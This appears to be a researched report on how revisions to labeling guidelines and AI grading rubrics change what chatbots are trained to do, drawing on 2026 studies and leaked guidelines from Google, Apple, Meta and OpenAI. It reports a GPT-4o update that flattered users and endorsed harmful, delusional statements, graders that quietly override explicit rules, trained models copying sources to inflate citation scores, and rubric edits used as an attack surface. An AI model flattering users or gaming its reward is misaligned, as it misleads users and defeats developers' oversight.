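Changing a definition in the rubric doesn't guarantee that the grader will use the new one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by moving every definition in a codebook to a different label. If the definition of "protest" appeared under the label "rally", for example, a model that followed the codebook would have to label a protest as a rally.

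They tried this on three collections of political texts, using ten rearrangements and 1,000 texts from each collection. The table shows how often a small open model, Mistral-7B, gave the label that matched each version:

| Texts | New definitions | Original definitions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of protests in the US | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
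| Sentences from party platforms | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Models rarely treated the new definitions as authoritative, and greater size didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the texts in the first two collections and for none in the third. It followed the original definitions for 45 to 57 percent of the texts.

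Training the models on human labels made them better at the ordinary task but also increased their adherence to the original definitions by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and collection. A developer who trains a grader on past labels may therefore make later revisions of the rubric less effective.

Changing the examples in the prompt helped much more. In another test, the researchers swapped the definitions of two common labels and gave the model labeled examples similar to each text. On the protest news, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1) against the new definitions when the examples kept their old labels, and 0.60 when the researchers relabeled them to match. Mishra and colleagues warn that if only the definitions change, a model may keep following an earlier policy that survives elsewhere, such as in its examples.

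Swapping labels is a much stranger request than an ordinary revision. The word "rally" already has a meaning, so a swapped definition looks like a mistake in the codebook. A company that narrows its slur rule keeps the label and moves its boundary, which the audit didn't test. The audited models were also much weaker than the best graders of late 2026. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that models can stick to earlier decisions but will also confidently apply an incorrect definition. Graders evidently use definitions, but a developer can't assume that a particular revision has taken effect.

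Even the order of the text can matter. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), four small open models used a codebook to classify political events. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised their average score from 0.46 to 0.63, so the models did use the text. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21 percent of their answers, even with the same labels and definitions. A policy team that reorganizes a rubric to make it easier to read may therefore also change the labels that models assign.

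The choice of criteria can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a grader's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria it scores at the same time. Liao and colleagues similarly found that graders are more lenient when they check many rules together.

### Trade-offs that the rubric leaves open

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "contains no slur" and "makes the complaint as strong as possible". The paraphrase does better on the first and the full quotation does better on the second. Unless the rubric includes a rule for such conflicts, it doesn't determine which response is better, but a grader will usually pick one anyway.

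Pan, Xia and colleagues (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026) call this silent value completion. The grader's verdict depends on a trade-off that nobody wrote down and that the grader doesn't state. To study it, they gave models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, along with an explicit rule. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the model had to report that the rules didn't decide the case. The instructions also banned choosing an answer because it won on more criteria.

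Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled all the clear cases correctly. But they picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. The researchers swapped the order of the two answers to rule out choices that depended on which came first. The models chose the same answer in both orders in 577 cases, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, consistent with the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

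With reasoning turned on, the three models tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, so better graders may largely remove this part of the problem. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When comparing actual answers under a rubric with no rule for conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating its assumption in 30 percent of 400 conflicts.

An explicit rule is also harder to apply to real text than to a table of results. In 45 cases with real answers, four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, but GPT-6.1 Sol still chose a winner in 16 of them, perhaps partly because it scored the individual criteria differently from the raters.

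When a guideline leaves a gap, human labelers may fill it in different ways, and a coordinator can notice the disagreement. If copies of one AI grader make every judgment, they may all fill the gap the same way. An unwritten rule can then affect the whole dataset while agreement between runs stays high.

### When the developer replaces the grader

A new grader model may fill those gaps or interpret the written criteria differently. In the rule-based example, suppose the company switches to a grader that is less sure the full quotation counts as quoting the user's own slur, and gives this a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.90. The rule and its weight stay the same, but the quotation's lead falls from 1 point to 0.16. After the same training, the model quotes the slur in 58 percent of complaints instead of 88 percent. The company could restore the old lead by refitting the weights, but only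 if someone notices that they no longer work.

These probabilities are invented, but real graders do differ a lot in accuracy. In tests by Mu and colleagues, the smallest grader was 44 percent accurate on the propositions and the largest was 94 percent accurate. Chatbots trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

Newer models aren't always interchangeable either. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored the same research proposals with an older and a newer model from each of three families, using the same rubric:

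| Change of grader | Average score | Change in the top 30 percent of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Clearly more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Possibly stricter | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% |

The newer Mistral model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, but wrote a specific explanation for each. Some of the turnover is probably variation between runs, though repeated runs agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 to 0.93. Research proposals differ from chatbot answers, so these percentages may not carry over.

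The effect on training depends on how the scores change. Many current methods compare each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If a new grader gives every answer one point less, the differences stay the same and the model learns the same thing. If the grader ranks the answers differently, the model learns to prefer different ones. If nearly all the answers get the same score, the model learns almost nothing from them.

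Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that upgrades differed in their effects. Across successively larger Qwen models, only the smallest step brought a reliable improvement, and successive releases of MiniMax's commercial models brought none. The wording around the criteria can change as well. To imitate a silent update, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the model and the list of criteria the same but told the grader to be "exacting" and to choose the lower of two scores when unsure. Someone who saw only the lower scores could easily conclude that the chatbot had become worse.

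Some evidence suggests that changing the grader can have little effect on overall quality. Shao and colleagues trained their research model once with OpenAI models as grader and rubric writer, and once with the much weaker Qwen3-8B in both roles. After 1,000 training steps, the first version averaged 59.6 across four tests and the second averaged 58.3. As with the two constitutions, though, the models could still differ on a narrow topic despite similar averages.

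### Different rules for different answers

Some methods apply only part of a long rule list to each answer. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method drew principles at random. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, instead chose five of 100 safety rules for each pair of answers. They favored rules relevant to the prompt and rules on which the two answers differed most, because those give the most information about which answer is better. They averaged each answer's five scores and labeled the answer with the higher average as preferred. A reward model trained on these labels ranked first for safety on a public leaderboard in January 2025.

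This saves effort, but it complicates revisions. Suppose the slur rule is the last of the five rules chosen for a pair of answers, and answer A beats answer B on it by 0.3. The other four rules together favor B by 0.2, so A wins by 0.1. The company then adds a privacy rule, on which B is better by 0.4. If the method selects the privacy rule in place of the slur rule, B wins by 0.6. The label has changed because the slur rule no longer applies to this pair, but nobody edited that rule, so its history would show no revision.

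### Rubrics that change during training

In the method that Tian and colleagues call RARE, software revises the rubric after looking at the model's latest answers. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to write video scripts from short requests. The version that worked best follows these steps:

1. The model writes eight scripts for the same request.
2. An AI grader scores each script on three to eight criteria. The reward is the script's total divided by the maximum possible total.
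3. The software looks for criteria on which all eight scripts received full marks. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every script, so it can't teach the model which script is better.
4. A second language model compares the scripts and writes up to three new criteria to replace those. Each one targets a flaw that some scripts have and the remaining criteria miss.
5. The grader scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. Scores on the other criteria stay as they were.
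6. The model learns from the new totals, and the software saves the revised rubric for the next time this request comes up.

In one case, all eight scripts for a ghost story met the criterion of including everything the user had asked for. The software replaced that criterion with one about whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

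Models trained with changing rubrics wrote better scripts, averaging 75.8 out of 100 on a test, compared with 72.0 for models trained with fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the test, so its scores might have favored scripts that fit its own criteria. But human raters also preferred the scripts from changing rubrics in 38 of 60 comparisons and the other scripts in 13.

Tian and colleagues also isolated the effect of a revision. They used a variant with one shared rubric for each of three kinds of video. At the first revision, they copied the partly trained model and continued training one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one, using the same data in the same order. After 20 training steps, the copy with the new rubric scored 0.79 points higher on average.

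This experiment is close to the missing one described in the previous section, but it used an AI grader, a small model, and criteria about the quality of scripts. The researchers didn't repeat the training under the old rubric with different random seeds, so it's hard to tell how much of the small difference is due to chance.

A criterion that every answer meets may still be worth keeping. Suppose a rubric forbids slurs that the user didn't type, and all eight answers to a prompt comply. Under this method, the software could replace that criterion with one about clarity or style. If the model later started adding slurs to its answers to that prompt, nothing in the rubric would penalize them. Tian and colleagues checked for this loss by testing new scripts against the replaced criteria. After the first pass through the training data, 87 percent of the scripts still met all of them, and by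 the end of training 90 percent did.

Some of the shortfall is probably due to chance. The software replaces a criterion when eight scripts in a row meet it, and the next eight may include a failure even if the model hasn't changed. Without a comparison run that kept the old criteria, one can't tell how much the replacement contributed to the shortfall. A failure rate of 10 percent may be acceptable for a script requirement, but a company would hardly accept it for a rule against volunteering slurs.

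DR Tulu keeps the initial criteria for each prompt throughout training. It removes later criteria when all the answers score the same on them, so a rule that the model always breaks can disappear along with the rules it always follows. RARE keeps criteria that every answer fails, because uniformly low scores may point to a requirement the model hasn't learned yet. DR Tulu's later criteria can penalize tricks that the initial rubric missed, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. Training with them raised average performance by up to 2 points.

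Other systems let models determine more of what gets rewarded. In *AMARIS* (2026), the instructions for a rubric-writing model include an example of moving from "No grammar errors" to "Use Socratic reasoning" once answers score well. The second criterion rewards a different quality, and a person who wants correct grammar may not want to be taught by questions. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model being trained writes the rubrics for its own reasoning, though only rubrics tied to the correctness of its final answers earn a reward.

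Ordinary quality checks may not catch a harmful change to a grading rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits can pass benchmark checks and still change a grader's preferences and the models trained on those preferences.

### Which kinds of drift remain

An AI grader applies a revised rubric immediately, without the gradual changeover that can happen with human labelers. It also avoids most of the drift in how labelers apply the same rules, as long as the developer keeps the same model, settings and rubric. If the grader's scores serve directly as the reward, there are no old labels to dilute a revision. But if the developer stores the grader's judgments in a dataset, they can stay in use after the rubric changes, just as human labels do. Replacing them costs less than replacing human labels, but the developer still has to decide to do it.

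AI graders don't remove the effect that matters most to users, because a revised rule can change what a chatbot permits whether a person or a model applies it. Unwritten rules also remain a problem, but they now come from the grading model's training and examples instead of conversations among labelers.

The new kinds of drift arise mostly because AI graders and written rubrics are easy to change. Replacing a grader is easier than replacing a workforce, and software can revise rubrics faster than people can read them. In one set of training runs for three kinds of video, RARE changed rubrics 3,336 times. The software saved each revised rubric, so a reviewer could in principle reconstruct every change, which is rarely possible with advice given to labelers in a meeting. Written rubrics make drift easier to trace if the developer also keeps the examples and the exact version of the grader.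 But they don't prevent drift, and a company that lets software rewrite its rubrics may know less about its current rules than one that employs human labelers.

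## Which guideline changes at AI companies are known?

People outside the companies have seen the wording of only a handful of guideline revisions, mostly because contract workers showed documents to journalists. The companies usually replied that their policy had not changed. The news reports seldom include evidence that a model behaved differently afterwards. In the best-known case where a model's behavior clearly changed, the company blamed a new source of feedback rather than a guideline.

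### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

OpenAI itself published one early change, the switch from helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training labels to truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluations.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summaries, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as the others did, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of the people who trained it.

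All these figures compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, so they measure the effect of the whole procedure. OpenAI would have needed a second model, trained on labels that put truthfulness first, to find out what the order of priorities contributed.

A charitable reader could say that OpenAI tested its model against a stricter standard than the one it had trained for. A critic could reply that anyone who read only about the final evaluations would get the wrong idea of what labelers had rewarded during training. Readers can weigh both views because OpenAI published both sets of priorities.

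### Google stops raters from skipping

The people who rate Google's Gemini mostly work for outside firms. One of these is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. In December 2024, TechCrunch obtained internal guidance for GlobalLogic's raters, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the wording before and after a revision:

- *Old text:* raters without "critical expertise" in a subject such as coding or math should "please skip this task".
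- *New text:* "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters should judge the parts they understand and add a note that they lack knowledge of the subject.

Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

This revision changed who applies the definition of a good answer but kept the definition itself. Comparing only the definitions in the two versions would miss this change, which could alter ratings on medical or legal questions a good deal.

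Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the new wording needn't make Gemini less accurate, because raters judge only what they understand. This defense is reasonable, since a person who knows no chemistry can still notice that an answer ignored a request for a table, and specialized prompts might otherwise get very few ratings. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass a prompt to someone better able to judge it.

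The new rule does little harm if Google ignores accuracy ratings from raters who noted that they didn't know the subject, but the effect could be large if it counts those ratings like any others. Suppose doctors prefer a correct medical answer to a polished but wrong one 90 percent of the time, while other raters do so half the time. If three-quarters of the ratings come from the other raters, the overall rate falls from 90 to 60 percent. Under the earlier example's assumptions (β at 0.5 and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often), training on those ratings would produce the correct answer 69 percent of the time instead of 99 percent.

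Those numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the ratings train the model. Google denies that the ratings train it directly. It told Engadget that, in aggregate, ratings help measure how well its systems work.

The denial may well be accurate, but guideline changes could still affect users. A company that measures its systems presumably acts on the results, for example when it chooses which of two candidate models to release. If a new rule leads raters to prefer the other candidate, users get a different model even though no rating was used to train it.

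The same workers also seem to do more than rate. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes a GlobalLogic "super rater", Ricardo Levario, who often graded and rewrote AI answers or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* (Tangermann) quotes another rater, who spoke of "editing" material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer and imagined a patient reading it. Rewriting answers is different from rating them, so a statement about ratings doesn't cover it. But raters often don't know how their work is used, so their descriptions of its purpose aren't decisive either.

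### Google's rule on repeating slurs

The Guardian reported the revision on which this report's running example is based. The 2025 rule let Gemini repeat slurs and explicit material from the user. Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed.

Google's reply could be true even though the guideline changed. A policy may be a single sentence, such as "the model does not generate hate speech", and leave the guideline to settle whether repeating a user's word counts as generating it. The revision may have corrected an old guideline that was stricter than the policy and led raters to mark down translations, summaries and complaints that the policy allowed.

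Critics can answer that users see only how a model behaves, so if Gemini used to leave out the slur and now prints it, the model has changed for them regardless of the policy's wording. The exemption also covers uses that are harder to defend than a workplace complaint. A novelist may want help editing an explicit scene, but a teenager could also type a sexual insult about a classmate and ask Gemini to turn it into a birthday card.

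Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids* reports that Reuters obtained a leaked Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules allowed "sensual" conversations with children, answers that affirmed a user's racist beliefs, and incorrect medical information. Meta told Reuters that it had removed the passages on romantic talk with children after the agency asked about them. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, quoted by Global News, distinguished a platform that lets users post troubling content from a company whose own chatbot produces it. Repeating a user's slur falls somewhere between the two, since the user chose the word but the chatbot prints it again.

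Neither the Gemini report nor the Meta report shows how often the chatbots did these things before and after a rule changed. If Gemini rarely repeated slurs before the change, the new rule may have had little effect.

### Consensus meetings and accuracy targets

The meetings in which Google's raters had to reach consensus can inflate agreement and favor forceful people, but they can also correct oversights, such as when a rater has missed a line of the answer. Nobody has published a comparison of the labels before and after the meetings, which would show how often raters changed their labels and in which direction.

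Fraizer reports that by May 2025 GlobalLogic had forbidden its content moderators to ask each other too many questions and expected them to be 97 percent accurate. If the company measures accuracy against an answer key based on the current guideline, a target that high would push moderators to adopt each revision quickly and discourage them from using their own judgment when the guideline fits a case badly.

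GlobalLogic probably limited questions because of a labor dispute. Union members had used the company's social channels to survey some 1,800 coworkers about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours, and it limited questions as the dispute grew. A content analyst might still welcome less discussion, because coders are supposed to work from the written text alone.

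Raters who are in a dispute with their employer may describe their work more harshly than others would. But GlobalLogic fired Levario and another organizer, so raters who still have jobs have a reason to keep quiet. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article. People's motives affect a description of a meeting much more than the wording of a guideline that a journalist has read.

It is also unclear how widely any of these rules applied. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on its contract with Google. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Workers at the other contractors could have had different instructions.

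### Apple's 2024 and 2025 documents

Politico made the most detailed comparison of two versions of a guideline. It compared the guideline used for rating Apple's AI models from 2024 to early 2025 with the version Apple issued in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. About 200 people at the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a translation and data company, worked from these documents. The table combines details from 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump's nonsense* (2025) and AppleInsider.

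| Subject | Old document | March 2025 document |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | Harmful, and marked by "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | No such section, but discrimination is still harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | Also diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
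| A user asks why Trump supporters are "so radical" | Possible discrimination by political affiliation | "Radical" may seem inflammatory, and applying it to a whole group can be stereotyping |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

Apple called claims that it had shifted its approach or policy "completely false". It said outside vendors evaluate its models on structured topics, which it updates regularly. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims completely false. He said his company had received more than 70 updates in the past year, none of which changed any policy. Politico noted that Shawe didn't specify which claims he meant, and 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple didn't deny the specific edits.

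MobileSyrup, which is openly hostile to Trump, says the edits were probably a response to his executive order against DEI policies. AppleInsider, an outlet just as openly sympathetic to Apple, says the company was merely updating its topics. In its account, calling a topic controversial means that contractors should check whether the model answers with more care, context and evidence, not that the model should take a side. AppleInsider adds that Apple has otherwise stood by its diversity programs, which would be odd for a company trying to please Trump.

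The March 2025 timing fits both political pressure and a routine update of the list, since Trump's return made DEI and vaccines more contentious. The additions of Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan look more like a general update. The number of mentions of Trump shows little by itself, since a longer set of examples would raise it, and 9to5Mac reports that the model's intended behavior toward Trump didn't change.

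The missing section on intolerance is harder to explain as an update of topics, because it defined a kind of harm. Suppose a user asks for an opinion piece against diversity training at work, and the model writes a polite one. Under the old text, a labeler could mark the answer as harmful because it shows a reluctance to embrace diversity. Under the new text, the labeler would check it for care and evidence, and would probably pass it if it didn't call for discrimination. Apple could run a bridge study to find out whether many labels changed in this way.

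Both documents treat the question about Trump supporters as a problem, but they give different reasons, which labelers may extend to different cases. A labeler who learns that the problem is discrimination by political affiliation might object to unfair treatment of any party's voters, while one who learns that the problem is the word "radical" might object when an answer applies it to climate activists. Different reasons had a similar effect on models in the earlier cheese experiment, but those models trained on text about the reasons. Here the reasons would have to change the labels before they could affect a model.

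Shawe's figure of 70 updates works out to more than one a week. Each update could be too small to count as a change of policy, even if together they amounted to one. For example, if each one changed the labels on 0.2 percent of items, always in the same direction and always on different items, a year of updates would change 14 percent of the labels. A person who checked each update separately could still honestly report that none of them changed the policy. Nothing in the reports suggests that Apple's updates added up like this, and many may have concerned formatting or new products.

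Nobody outside Apple could easily have tested the effect on a model. Politico's report suggested that the work was for a rumored chatbot, and AppleInsider guessed that it was for a new version of Siri. The public did not have access to versions of either product from both before and after March 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Everyone could see that the behavior of OpenAI's GPT-4o had changed, but no one has reported a changed guideline. OpenAI released an update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it four days later. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements by users. OpenAI's initial explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

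In a longer account, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed its combined changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes favor more agreeable answers, so their feedback probably amplified the shift.

A small calculation shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The developer adds the two scores, after multiplying the feedback by a weight. With β at 0.5 and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, training has these results:

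| Weight of user feedback | Lead of the frank answer | Model gives the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 27% |

The labelers' guideline, their labels and the reward model trained on them could be identical in all three rows. Users who press the buttons are in effect labelers with no guideline, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct or that it was kind, depending on the user.

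OpenAI had a good reason to add this user feedback, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A critic could also fairly say that a company should expect flattery if it rewards its chatbot for pleasing people, and that satisfied users are good for business.

This is better evidence about a model than any of the leaks. OpenAI knew which signals it had changed, and large numbers of people could observe the result. Withdrawing the update is strong evidence that the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part of the update was, because OpenAI replaced the whole model. OpenAI's explanation is what it believes about the combined effect of several changes. It also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases.

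OpenAI's review process failed to catch the problem before release, and the company named its own behavior tests as one of the main reasons. If OpenAI could release a much more flattering model without realizing it, Apple and Google could sincerely deny that their revisions changed anything and still be wrong.

### The guides for OpenAI's contractors

By September 2026, OpenAI was paying contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes internal guides, Slack channels and a rating system that the news site 404 Media had seen. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, sometimes alongside a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. They summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several possible answers. Contractors also train ChatGPT not to present itself as human. Cox mentions lawsuits alleging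 that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to several suicides.

One OpenAI guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Labelers have to decide for themselves what "appropriately warm" means. Warmth that suits someone whose father has just died may be flattery when a user asks for an opinion on a first novel. Adding one example of an overly warm answer could change many labels without changing the definition.

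Cox's report is evidence of what OpenAI was asking for in 2026, but it doesn't establish a revision. It doesn't compare the guides with earlier ones, so it can't show whether the instructions on sycophancy came before or after the failed update. In its reply, which concerned privacy, OpenAI said that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors read them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

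A second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), suggests that labels don't always follow the guidelines. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

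One saboteur makes little difference. If labelers normally choose the better answer 80 percent of the time and 5 percent of the labels come from people who reverse their choices, the rate falls to 77 percent. In the usual example, the trained model gives the better answer 92 percent of the time instead of 94. Contractors who use AI to label could have a larger effect, because many of them may rely on the same few models. Their labels would then share those models' biases, including any bias toward long or agreeable answers, regardless of the guide's instructions on warmth.

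OpenAI's projects employ reviewers to catch contractors who use AI. The reviewers have their own guide, which prohibits AI detection tools as unreliable and forbids reviewers to tell contractors why they suspect AI, since that would make cheating easier to hide. This secrecy is sensible, but it also keeps honest contractors from learning which habits look suspicious. Reviewers look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. A contractor who hears about a dismissal might write differently or slow down, and so follow a rule that isn't in the labeling guideline.

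### Which revisions become public

A revision reaches the press only if someone with access to the text is willing to share it and a journalist finds it interesting. Contractors who are unhappy with their work are more likely to share one, and journalists are more likely to report an edit that mentions Trump, slurs or children than a new rule for date formats. Even in the Apple case, Politico compared two documents from a period in which the contractor received dozens of updates, and articles about Politico's report focused on the most political passages. The share of these cases that look alarming therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary revisions change what a model values.

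The selection can also hide important changes. A company that keeps its labeling in-house has fewer people who might leak a guideline. Perhaps only a few engineers, and no underpaid contractors, read the rubric for an AI grader. As AI graders do more of the labeling, outsiders may lose most of the little information they have now, even if companies revise their guidelines more often. Companies' own accounts are also selective. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update only after users had noticed the flattery. A change in how a chatbot discusses Kashmir might never draw enough complaints to prompt an explanation.

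Journalists could make such reports much stronger by also testing the models from before and after a revision. But they usually get a document months after it takes effect, and by then the company may have withdrawn the older model. In that case, they can compare the two only if someone tested the older model earlier and kept the requests and answers.

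## How can one tell whether a revision clarifies a rule or changes it?

Google and Apple both responded to reports about revised guidelines by saying that their policies hadn't changed. A policy team can check such a statement by reading the old text to see whether it already settled the cases that the new text covers. It can also have people label the same answers under both versions and count the labels that change. The two checks may give different results, because a revision that faithfully expresses the old rule can still change many labels if labelers had been misreading the old text.

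### Four kinds of revision

Suppose the guideline forbids slurs that the model introduces and allows it to repeat the user's own. A team could revise it in at least four ways:

| Kind of revision | Example | Labels that should change |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying wording | "Slurs introduced by the model" becomes "slurs that don't appear in the user's message" | Few, in no particular direction |
| Repairing a defect | The definition covers altered spellings, but an example marks a slur with asterisks as acceptable, so the team corrects the example | Those of answers that labelers judged by the faulty example |
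| Extending to new cases | The rule for text now also covers words inside images that the model draws | Those of cases the old rule didn't cover |
| Reordering priorities | When avoiding a slur conflicts with making a complaint stronger, strength now comes first | Those of answers on which the two aims conflict |

Reordering priorities is the easiest change to miss, because every definition stays the same. Under the new order, for example, the model might write out a slur that the user only described. OpenAI's two orders of priority for InstructGPT differed in this way.

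Actual revisions are harder to sort. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) had two annotators mark diseases, symptoms, tests and other clinical terms in 317 research abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders. The paper lists the early and final versions of seven rules, five of which are shown below. It does not sort the rules into kinds, so the last column is this report's interpretation.

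| Early practice | Final rule | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators split phrases like "12 months after onset of symptoms" inconsistently | "12 months" is a duration and "onset of symptoms" a time point | Clarification |
| MRI sequences such as FLAIR count as imaging tests | They count as imaging sequences | Repair |
| "Heidenhain variant" doesn't count as sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | It does | Repair |
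| "Autopsy" covers only explicit mentions of the procedure | It also covers words such as "pathologically" | Extension |
| "Died" and "death" don't count as complications | They do | Extension or repair |

The rule about death shows why a clarification can be hard to tell from a change. One table in the paper defines complications as secondary conditions "or end-stage outcomes", which includes death. A fuller table defines a complication as a secondary medical condition that arises as the disease progresses, which arguably excludes death. The revision repairs an oversight under the first definition but widens the category under the second. Either way, it increases the number of complications counted for a fatal disease.

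A sixth rule changed labels without changing their meaning. Annotators first marked the whole phrase "sensitivity of 61%" and later only "61%". A strict comparison would count every such label as different, so a team has to decide beforehand what counts as a flip. The paper's list of definitions still gives "sensitivity of 85%" as an example, which fits the earlier rule. Outdated examples like this can keep an AI grader applying the old rule, as Mishra and colleagues warned.

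Dao and colleagues applied their final decisions to the older training labels, so the published dataset should follow one set of rules. But they did not keep separate copies of the two annotators' earlier labels or report how many labels each rule changed, so nobody can now work out how much difference the rule about death made.

### Does the old rule already decide the case?

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a procedure for deciding which errors justify a revision. They had a language model apply a published codebook, then looked for categories in which its labels often differed from the reference labels that human coders had assigned. For each pattern of errors, a reviewer reads five to ten of the affected documents and chooses one of four explanations:

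- *Model error.* The codebook clearly supports the reference label. The text stays as it is.
- *Reference-label problem.* The codebook clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels. The text again stays as it is.
- *Codebook defect.* The text is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clarifying the existing concept would fix it. The team revises the text, provided that the same faulty clause explains most of the cases reviewed.
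- *Substantive issue.* Only a new criterion would settle the case. Adding one would extend or alter the concept, so it needs a separate justification from experts in the subject.

One of the codebooks Tai and Li revised sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. It defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but a note required the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds" or marks of torture. Tai and Li added that the report must indicate that someone singled out the victim, and moved other unexplained deaths to the category "other". They count this as a repair because the definition already required targeting. Someone tracking assassinations over the years would still need to know about the change, since the count could fall even if the violence stayed the same.

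They did not revise the definition of another weak category, government attacks on civilians, even though the model found only 46 percent of these attacks in the sample used for diagnosis. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants had different reference labels, some as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on militants. Rewriting the definition to match those labels would have built their inconsistency into it.

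By this test, Google's 2025 slur revision clarified the existing rule if the company's policy already exempted quotations. If the policy had never addressed quotations, the revision added a new criterion, which meant deciding what the chatbot may say.

Labelers may also follow conventions that the old written rule leaves out. Tai and Li's other codebook classifies politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit or blame. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after rounds of training and refinement, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Suppose the original team now added to the text a convention that its coders had always followed. The edit would clarify the rule for those coders, who would go on labeling as before, but it would change the rule for newcomers and AI graders, who never learned the convention and would now label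 differently.

Higher accuracy after a revision doesn't show whether the revision clarified the rule or changed it. Tai and Li measured F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. On documents held back for testing, their two revisions of the violence codebook raised F1 for "other" from 0.43 to 0.54. They caution that such a gain means only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. If those labels follow the old rule, deliberately changing the rule should lower the score, however well the new text is written.

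The result also depends on the model. A revision that Tai and Li developed with Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 score for statements that share credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. A company should therefore test a revision on the grader that will apply it.

### Sending experts to the cases where models disagree

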